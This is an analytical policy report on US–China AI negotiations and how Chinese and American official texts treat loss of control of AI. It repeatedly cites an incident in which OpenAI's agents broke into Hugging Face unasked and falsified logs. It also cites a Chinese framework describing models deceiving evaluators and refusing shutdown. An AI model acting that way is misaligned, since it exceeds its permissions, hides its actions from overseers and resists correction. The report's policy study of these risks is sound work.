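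Most of the post attacks Anthropic. It accuses Claude Code, the company's programming tool, of sending data about users to remote servers without their consent and of deciding for itself which actions need permission. It also says the US government weakened its order on testing models before release by cutting the government's access from 90 days to 30 and keeping the scheme voluntary. The post then argues that if an American company defines the safety boundary for frontier models, its competitors will always end up on the unsafe side.

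The first condition, which follows from that worry, is that negotiators separate security threats from mere technological competition, using a scientific definition that both sides accept. The post's main example of confusing the two is Washington's habit of calling Chinese models a security threat when they are only cheaper and more open. The post then offers that the two countries could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause serious harm, as long as nobody secretly interfered with ordinary research and business.

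This demand is reasonable, and the Center for American Progress wanted to make it the basis of the September talks. It is hard to apply to misuse, because a cheap Chinese model that also helps hackers is both a competitor and a threat. It is easier to apply to loss of control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no country or company gained an advantage over a rival, so nobody could reasonably call concern about the attack a trade weapon.

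Yet the post mentions neither loss of control nor the attack on Hugging Face. The attack had been public for six weeks and would have made a stronger case against American companies than complaints about user data. The offer also covers only dangerous "capabilities", meaning what a model can do, but an agent with ordinary hacking skills becomes dangerous when it uses them unasked. Negotiators could satisfy the first condition by listing forbidden skills, without discussing whether people can stop a system that has them.

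The second condition is that Washington prove its rules bind American companies. Before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks, the post says, the United States should investigate its own companies, make them explain their "identification mechanisms", and require independent audits. The Center for American Progress replied that most of this was already happening. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington had also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Its licensing system exempts Chinese open models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

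The Center's reply shows that American companies face real constraints, but it offers Beijing less proof of this, because the licensing system is secret and the audits are more than a year away. The reply also doesn't address the identification mechanisms, which seem to be how Anthropic's software works out who and where its users are. The demand about these mechanisms concerns Anthropic's treatment of Chinese customers and has little to do with AI safety.

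Beijing did not hold to either condition. The post said that negotiations would be meaningless until the two sides settled who defines the safety boundary, but Bessent and He Lifeng met three weeks later without settling it. The conditions look more like an opening position than requirements for talks.

The account returned to the subject after the summit in a milder tone. Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) ("Picking the low-hanging fruit of US–China AI cooperation"), published on 1 October, cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short and that the two sides had mostly explained their attitudes and concerns. The article proposed that they now decide together which model behaviours count as "serious loss of control" (严重失控), which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.

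The October article comes closer to a joint acknowledgment than the August post, because it treats loss of control as a subject the two governments should define together. But it presents the incident channel and the prevention of misuse as the areas ready for action.

### Open models, poorer countries and the Party's security

China's AI diplomacy relies on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numerical values the model runs on. Asia Times reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, around its July conference in Shanghai. Controls on dangerous models could weaken what China offers these partners. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies or switch them off. If Beijing signed a statement about people being unable to stop an AI system, Americans could ask why Chinese companies release models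 that nobody can withdraw.

After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight Kimi K3 model in July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Tsinghua CISS, Brookings' partner in the Track II talks. Each side now accuses the other of setting traps. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), a CCTV reporter asked about a claim in The Economist that China's open-source AI was a trap.

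One reply is that the July incidents happened inside American companies, during tests, so a statement about that danger would not need to mention whether developers later publish their models. Bessent is also unlikely to want a text that condemns open models, since he told the House committee that he wanted more American ones to make the Chinese alternatives less attractive. This reply holds for now, but it would fail if an open model could do what OpenAI's agents did, because no company could then contain it. The Center for American Progress noted that some experts had read Xi's July speech as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models if security problems arose.

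Chinese officials also present access to AI as a matter of fairness. In June the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Li, writing from a Chinese state think tank in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善*, said that China and the United States should help developing countries acquire computing power and skills, and warned against turning safety standards into weapons. If the two powers announced a danger together, it could look to other countries as though they were preparing to ration the technology. A sentence that restricts nobody's access is hard to describe as rationing, but Beijing might still ask for a line promising access, which would make the text longer and harder to agree on.

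The Party's hold on power, which Chinese officials call political security, comes before either concern. According to Mint, China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, wrote an article that put political security at the centre of the AI problem and listed American models among the dangers. A ministry that fears foreign espionage won't readily tell a rival how Chinese systems fail. This fear is a stronger reason to refuse to share incident reports or test models together than to refuse an acknowledgment, which would reveal nothing about any Chinese system.

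### Why Xi might prefer to say it alone

When Xi calls for human control of AI in his own statements, he decides what the phrase means, and nobody has the standing to ask how well China is maintaining that control. A joint text would give American officials standing to ask how Chinese laboratories test their models, and they could quote Beijing's own demand that rules bind the country proposing them.

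Joint acknowledgment would also mean accepting an American agenda. American officials raised loss of control in Geneva, and according to Yuyuan Tantian's October article, Americans have repeatedly asked in Track II talks whether Chinese companies, experts and ordinary people worry about it. Amodei's supporters could then cite China's signature as evidence of the danger that the chip restrictions he favors are supposed to address.

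Beijing appears to prefer discussing misuse of AI to discussing loss of control. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said in a Newsweek interview that the two countries should jointly install "guardrails and brakes", but he described the purpose of the November round as preventing "misuse and abuse", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lianhe Zaobao that the two sides agree on the need for safety but disagree about who defines the rules and how safety relates to development. He suggested starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants.

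Beijing could ask for a clause saying that safety must not become an excuse to hold back another country's development. That would answer most of the Chinese objections, but Harding's warning should lead Washington to refuse such a clause. A bare sentence acknowledging the risk suits American drafters but gives Beijing the least protection.

### What Beijing could gain

The best reason for Beijing to sign is that the danger, for now, comes mainly from American companies. If Trump signed a statement acknowledging that people could lose control of AI, Chinese officials would have grounds to ask what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing about it. Beijing could then get much of what the second condition required without waiting for an American audit.

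An accident in an American laboratory could also reach China. Nothing about the July attack suggests that a national border would have stopped OpenAI's agents. Bloomberg reports that Chinese companies still use Anthropic's products despite the company's ban, so a failure at Anthropic could affect them directly. Li wrote that all of humanity would suffer the consequences of a serious accident and that a single country has almost no room for trial and error. Li proposed that the two governments notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

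It is less clear how much Chinese leaders fear such an accident. According to Bloomberg, officials worried that someone would use Mythos against China and asked why Anthropic denied them access for normal purposes. Both concerns are about who has the model. The Center for American Progress infers that Beijing fears American companies most. This is plausible after July, but the clearest published support comes from scholars and Yuyuan Tantian, not from the leadership.

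China may not remain a bystander. Tsinghua CISS observed that the heads of American and Chinese frontier laboratories were speaking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. As Chinese companies approach the same frontier, an admission that control could fail will apply to them as much as to OpenAI, and Beijing will find it harder to sign one as a country that only questions others.

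## How far Chinese official documents recognise loss of control

Chinese diplomats are unlikely to agree to wording that their leaders have not already used, so China's documents limit what a joint text could contain. These documents differ in authority. Ministries and newspapers repeat what Xi says, while the Foreign Ministry's initiatives state policy for foreign readers. Technical committees write guidance that regulators may later make binding, and a minister's signed article mainly shows what worries his ministry.

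Officials at all these levels write about control, but they have different dangers in mind.

| Source | Wording | What the passage concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of a government expert committee, 2019 | 安全可控, "secure and controllable" | A general quality of the technology |
| Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN, July 2023 | A "runaway wild horse" and a "stop button" | Systems escaping human control |
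| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 可控性, "controllability"; 恶用滥用, "malicious use and abuse" | A quality of the technology; misuse by terrorists and criminals |
| Xi at the Politburo, April 2025 | 前所未遇风险挑战, "risks and challenges never met before" | Risk in general |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A "human control system"; "loss of control over knowledge" of weapons | Systems escaping human control; misuse |
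| Defence Ministry, March 2026 | 防止失控, officially "avoid technological runaway" | Armed forces handing decisions to machines |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | "Forestall loss of control"; 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control" | AI as a whole, next to misuse |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | 滥用, "abuse", by 敌对势力, "hostile forces" | Hostile use and political security |

### Xi's speeches

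In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and 前所未遇风险挑战, "risks and challenges never met before". Zhang Xin (2025) quoted the sentence in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion piece for the news site Huanqiu, and then listed the risks, starting with algorithmic bias and ending with 技术失控, "technology out of control". That phrase is Zhang's, and Xi's sentence does not mention any particular danger. Xi also told officials that month to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*), which is mostly a goal for competing with other countries.

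Xi went further on 17 July 2026, opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". The second of his four recommendations, after encouraging open source and cooperation, was 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, to "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". Under that heading, CCTV News reported, he called for attention to 内生和衍生风险, meaning risks that arise within AI and from its use. He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, protection against 滥用恶用 (abuse and malicious use), and AI that is 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control".

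*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the clearest line in the speech from the official English text. Xi says that because AI is advancing at "a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He attributes the risk to the technology's speed and mentions no enemy, so he does not seem to be talking about misuse. His call for measures also implies that control could be lost. MIRI's summary, that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", goes a little further than he did, because he asked for precautions without describing how a system might escape.

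The timing of the speech suggests that Xi was not reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI linked to its own agents three days later.

Chinese-language coverage gave more prominence to the promise of control. CCTV News put human control in its headline, and neither its short report nor the longer summary by the Hong Kong news site HK01 included the line about loss of control. According to HK01, Xi spoke about human control and in the next sentence opposed 泛化国家安全概念 (stretching the concept of national security), which is how Beijing describes American chip restrictions. American drafters who wanted only the first idea would have to ask Beijing to separate the two.

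The phrase 安全可控 is weaker evidence than the line about loss of control because it predates frontier AI, so an official who repeats it may or may not have runaway agents in mind. A government expert committee made it one of eight principles in the 2019 *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for the New Generation of AI"). When People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, returned to Xi's speech on 1 December 2026, it used the older phrase and called it an important condition for high-quality development.

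### What Beijing has told other governments

China's representatives abroad have sometimes been blunter than Xi. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that governments must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". MIRI quotes him as wanting humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The stop button remark comes close to acknowledging loss of control. Three years later, according to HK01, Xi compared AI to a 千里马, the fine steed of Chinese proverb, which should run both fast and steadily.

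In October 2023 the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks governments to keep improving the 可控性, "controllability", of AI, along with its security, reliability and fairness. The Chinese text on 安全内参, a cybersecurity news site, also calls for joint action against 恶用滥用, "malicious use and abuse", by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion in other countries, which concerns control of information. 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an English version that China's Commerce Ministry reposted from the internet regulator's website, refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". These risks could include losing control, but the phrase does not mention it specifically.

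The Initiative also calls on countries, especially major powers, to be "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) in their military use of AI. The White House used almost the same words in its account of the Lima meeting 13 months later. This suggests that American officials can accept Chinese wording when it commits them to little, although the phrase is common enough in diplomacy that the match could be a coincidence.

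Two later statements are less specific. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He was describing what governments might do to each other. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Beijing announced on 26 July 2025, renewed China's call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", according to MIRI. That phrase refers to an arrangement between governments but does not specify the dangers it should protect them from. MIRI compiled these quotations to show that China wants to cooperate, so its memo is useful for finding the most encouraging statements but not for judging how typical they are.

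The Defence Ministry has used the word 失控, but in a narrower sense that concerns the danger of military automation. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a question about American military use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's statement is headlined 由人主导、防止失控, which is translated in its English version as upholding "human primacy" and avoiding "technological runaway". Jiang objected to AI having too much influence on decisions in war and to algorithms holding the power of life and death. His concern is close to what Bessent says the two presidents agreed on in Shenzhen, but Jiang raised it while criticising Washington.

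### The safety frameworks

TC260, a technical committee, has written the most detailed official Chinese treatment of loss of control. It drafts national cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The first version contains principles and guidelines aimed mainly at companies, according to its summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

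Sheehan and Singer (2025) studied the second version closely in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 issued that version with the national computer emergency response centre, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The acknowledgments name influential technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The document is therefore good evidence of what the people who advise Chinese regulators could agree on.

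Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, including loss of control in two senses. In one passage, TC260 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It fears that extremists could obtain this knowledge through an AI system, which is misuse. One remedy it proposes is to leave sensitive data in those fields out of training.

The other sense is the one that matters for a joint acknowledgment. A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of human control first in its list of principles. It calls for a "human control system" at critical stages of AI systems, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong, and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote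 in an expert commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, and gave AI "evolving uncontrollable behavior" as an example.

These remedies would have been of limited use against the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A circuit breaker stops an agent only if someone has noticed what the agent is doing, and OpenAI learned of the attack only after it had ended. The remedies predate the attack by ten months, but monitoring agents is harder than stopping them.

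Version 2.0 is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to an American standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but they expect Chinese authorities to turn theirs into binding rules much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first version, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The standard will grade systems by their level of intelligence, the nature of their use and the scale of their use. Grading by intelligence could one day allow Chinese regulators to treat the most capable models differently without having to mention loss of control.

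Sheehan and Singer also think the document was mainly meant for Chinese readers. It has an English translation, but it was released during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. If they are right, the passage on human control was written mainly for Chinese engineers and regulators, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech at the UN.

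TC260 issued version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, ten days before the Washington summit. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the new version adopts 强化风险意识、确保安全可控 as a guiding principle, word for word from the heading in Xi's July speech. An opinion column on the Korean news site OhmyNews says the new version discusses cases in which models deceived evaluators and refused commands to shut down, which would be the most direct official Chinese reference to a system resisting its operators. The column also describes an appendix on managing AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

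These measures address what went wrong at OpenAI much more closely than version 2.0's circuit breakers do. But the columnist also reports that version 3.0 classifies supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun cited the new framework on 15 September and said Beijing takes AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. If the column is right, "inherent risks" can mean a model that will not shut down or an American ban on chip sales, and an American negotiator would have to ask which one Beijing means.

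### What companies must actually do

Sheehan and Singer found that China's binding AI rules have so far aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, made the same point more sharply in 2025. He criticised Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, for seeing too much agreement between Chinese and foreign ideas of 人工智能安全 ("AI safety").

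Singer had relied partly on a pledge to test models for safety, which 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville compared it with standards that the Cyberspace Administration released three months later, which ten of the 17 companies had helped to write. The standards require developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and update them at least monthly. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观). A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

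Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave only a stock answer about the government's work for ethnic minorities. He tested only three chatbots with a few questions, but the answers fit the standard he describes.

He makes a strong case about what the Chinese state enforces. A Chinese company must register a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before launch, so a wrong answer about Taiwan can keep a product off the market. Version 2.0 only recommends circuit breakers. His case about what officials believe is weaker, because a government can both censor chatbots and fear runaway agents, and he does not discuss version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer themselves conclude that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, "in both rhetoric and practice".

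### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 issued version 3.0. It appeared in 中国网信 (China Cyberspace), a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. The Los Angeles Times read it as a warning about runaway AI, and an American official thought it reflected Beijing's private thinking. If they were right, the article would be the best evidence that the people responsible for the Party's security fear losing control of AI. Other press reports described it as a warning about hostile use of AI.

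Chen lists six risks, and the Chinese text supports the second reading. The financial news site JRJ reproduced most of the list, and UDN quoted the part of the sixth risk that JRJ omitted.

The first risk concerns 政治安全, "political security". Chen writes that 敌对势力, "hostile forces", use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against China. The second is cyberattack, and he gives Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of models that make hacking cheaper. The third is espionage, including Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign AI products. The fourth is that countries with an advantage in AI use export controls and closed models to hold others back. The sixth is that AI is changing warfare, for which he cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

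Only the fifth risk comes near loss of control. Chen writes that AI disrupts social governance because algorithms are opaque, training data can be poisoned, and it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision. He adds that laws and ethical principles often lag behind the technology. The problem he describes is the state's difficulty in regulating AI, not AI escaping human control.

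Chen mentions agents when discussing espionage. He says that open-source agent tools such as "Lobster" (龙虾), which became a craze in China in early 2026, have structural problems because outsiders can take over their permissions remotely and users' information leaks. His concern is that other people could take control of such an agent. He does not raise what it might do by itself, which an official worried about runaway AI would probably have asked about.

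Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concluded that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, contrasted him with Americans who warn that AI may escape control. His remedies are consistent with Bloomberg's reading. According to UDN, the first is 坚持党的全面领导, upholding the Party's overall leadership, and the others include a supervision platform, better early warning and more of China's own technology. The headline of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) could mislead an English reader, because "control" there refers to controlling risk.

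The Los Angeles Times' description therefore looks wrong, or at least much too strong. Xi's language about control may well appear before the six risks, where Chen goes through Xi's statements on AI under eight headings, but Chen would be quoting his leader there. The dangers that Chen himself chose to describe are different from loss of control. The Center for American Progress may still be right that a rogue system could threaten the Party's rule, but version 2.0 of the framework supports this better. Sheehan and Singer see in it a fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control.

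According to World Journal, citing The New York Times, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thought the article showed that Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest and would not compromise its data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. Beijing accepted the incident channel 11 days later, but calls about incidents do not require it to compromise on either.

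The article is weaker evidence about the Chinese government as a whole. Chen's ministry exists to fight spies and subversion, so he was likely to write about enemies. Within two days of the article's publication, a committee under the same regulator that runs the magazine had issued version 3.0, and Guo had spoken of AI getting out of control. American negotiators who want to discuss loss of control will find much more about it in the work of China's technical bodies and diplomats than in its security chief's writing.

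### How worried Chinese policy experts are

An official document that lists 30 risks cannot show how much each one worries the people who wrote it. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, a newsletter essay by Matt Sheehan from the spring of 2026, describes two surveys he ran on this question, one in early 2024 and the other in early 2026. In each, about 12 Chinese specialists who inform government regulation and company policy ranked a list of AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade.

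In 2024 they ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. By 2026 it had risen to second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. "Catastrophic risk" was also among the choices, so it must have trailed both by a wide margin by then. That category is broader than loss of control, which probably worried the group even less on its own.

Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". The participants were not a random sample, and their rankings of the risks may not have matched their private views. The second survey came before the alarm over Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show what participants thought by the autumn. Its results do fit the binding rules, which began with misinformation, and the policy documents of 2025 and 2026, in which jobs became more prominent.

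Some Chinese scientists with official connections worry far more. Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks, according to MIRI. His colleague Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI risks causing human extinction. Their institute represents China on AI safety abroad, which makes them natural partners for American experts, but Sheehan's surveys suggest that they are not typical of the specialists who advise the regulators.

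Vice-premier He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side in the talks with Bessent, may matter more than less senior people. Sheehan has heard that He Lifeng became worried about AI's effect on employment and commissioned a study of it, but stresses that this is rumour. If it is true, the Chinese official best placed to put loss of control on the agenda is more concerned about employment.

Sheehan's account of how employment quickly became an official concern suggests what might change this. In the summer of 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter partly blaming robotaxis for ruining its drivers. Two weeks later, one of the robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian was not seriously hurt, but a loud public argument followed, and several influential specialists separately told Sheehan that it changed how officials thought about AI and work. By August 2025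 the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessments of the risk to employment, and within months a standards group had written guidance on them.

The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, but it happened inside one American company and damaged another. It gave Chinese officials a reason to criticise OpenAI and did not leave them with angry drivers to answer to, as in Wuhan. They would find it harder to treat a similar failure at a Chinese laboratory as another country's problem.

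## How far US policy has recognised loss of control, from Biden to Trump

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked the most explicit federal text on loss of control. His own documents cover the subject more than his speeches suggest, but they usually describe control as a quality the government wants in the AI it buys, and rarely mention that people could lose it.

### Biden's order and memorandum

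Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about two weeks before he met Xi at Woodside. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out duties for companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

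His examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is a form of loss of control in which a system misleads the people watching it or hides what it is doing. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026 when they falsified logs.

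The reporting rules suggest that Biden's drafters had the model itself in mind, although the phrase, read literally, could also cover a criminal who uses a model to hide from the authorities. Companies had to give the government the results of their safety tests, including tests for "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", meaning that a model copies itself or spreads to other computers. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make demands of industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company whose model had copied itself in a test would have had to tell the government, but would not have needed its permission to release the model.

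Biden also wanted to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Because US policy now recognised loss of control, American officials also had a reason to raise it with Beijing, which they did in Geneva seven months later.

Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as National Security Memorandum 25, on 24 October 2024, three weeks before he met Xi in Lima. In it, he told the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to lead voluntary tests of frontier models covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". By late April 2025 the institute was to examine at least two models before their release, checking whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the building of other models with dangerous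 abilities. Biden defined AI safety to include "unintended behavior" as well as malicious use and accidents.

The memorandum's wording is close to loss of control but less direct than the 2023 order's. An agent that carries out an attack "autonomously" may still be doing what a hacker told it to do. "Unintended behavior" covers a runaway agent, but also a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. Trump could have kept most of the memorandum's testing programme without believing that any AI system would escape its developers, and for a while he did leave it in place.

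### From Paris to the AI Action Plan

In *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, the law firm Linklaters took Trump's revocation of the 2023 order as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that it told officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. The October 2024 memorandum nonetheless stayed formally in force for another 16 months. The AI Safety Institute also survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

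Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments about the new administration's attitude to AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He did warn about authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and propaganda. He also advised listeners to ask who would benefit from a safety rule requested by a large company, a suspicion that Bessent repeated to Congress in September 2026. Vance did not mention the possibility of losing control of AI.

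The Trump White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and should remove regulatory barriers. But it also contains a section on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings to explain its outputs), control and robustness. The plan describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and their behaviour as hard to predict, and it recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

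They gave the practical reason that commanders can't rely on a system in a matter of life and death if nobody can predict what it will do. The plan's discussion of dangers from frontier models concentrates on misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and does not list loss of control as a danger. But the argument that loss of control could happen starts from the same premise, that developers do not understand their own models well enough to predict them. A Trump official who wanted to justify acknowledging the risk could begin with the passage on predictability.

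By the end of 2025, California had gone further than the federal government in recognising loss of control. A state law adopted in September requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents, including loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. In December, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws, which the White House regarded as an obstacle to a single national policy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with American leadership and "dominance across many domains", and cites neither loss of control nor misuse as a reason for the policy.

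### What changed after Mythos

In a May 2026 Los Angeles Times article on the planned AI channel, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw AI as a race that only one country could win. Jake Sullivan said in the same article that Mythos had changed the administration's relaxed view of AI within weeks.

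Trump's own view had not settled. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reported that some officials compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May but cancelled the event. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the lead over China.

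He signed a revised order 12 days later. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The government would see a model up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, instead of up to 90, and officials would also consult the commerce secretary. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

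Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about hacking. It tells several agencies to build a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was very good at deceiving its developers but only average at hacking would not qualify. Developers of covered models can choose to give the government early access and help it pick the partners who get the model next.

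The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That works when a person directs the attack, but six weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and prosecutors would have had trouble finding an offender of the kind Trump had described. The order's text recognises only the risk that people will misuse AI.

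People nevertheless described the order in very different ways. Senator Bernie Sanders called it "good news" that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat" (California Insider, *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*). The White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models at all (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Sanders was right that the order recognises a threat from hackers, but it does not support a wider reading.

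The Center for American Progress and Mark MacCarthy call the resulting arrangement a licensing system, but Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In practice, the government has more power over companies than the order suggests, because its use of export controls against two Anthropic models gives developers good reason to volunteer.

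Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework addresses loss of control, because it is not public. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design it, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed the rules at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting its own rules. The reviewers may well test whether models evade oversight, particularly since July. If they do, Washington has recognised the risk, but in a document it cannot show to Beijing or US voters.

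### A definition of control, signed by Trump

Trump replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026, three days after the order on hacking. It requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines "controllable" to mean that people can monitor how a system works and what it produces, and can correct it when necessary. It defines "steerable" to mean that they can shape its "internal behavior" to suit their chosen objectives.

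Trump signed a text that defines loss of control and misalignment by their opposites, and he told agencies to prioritise research on preventing both. He did not present either as a danger to the public. The requirement covers only AI that the national security agencies use, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in a company test.

Trump also requires the agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Klare links this to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused in February to let the military use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. So control in the memorandum partly means control over the supplier, which can conflict with control over the AI itself. If a model misbehaved during an operation, its developer might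 be the first to notice and the best able to shut it down, but would need official approval to do so.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as dealing with "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether intentional or not. This definition is a poor starting point for the channel with Beijing, where the two governments still have to define an incident. It would not clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents' performance had not degraded.

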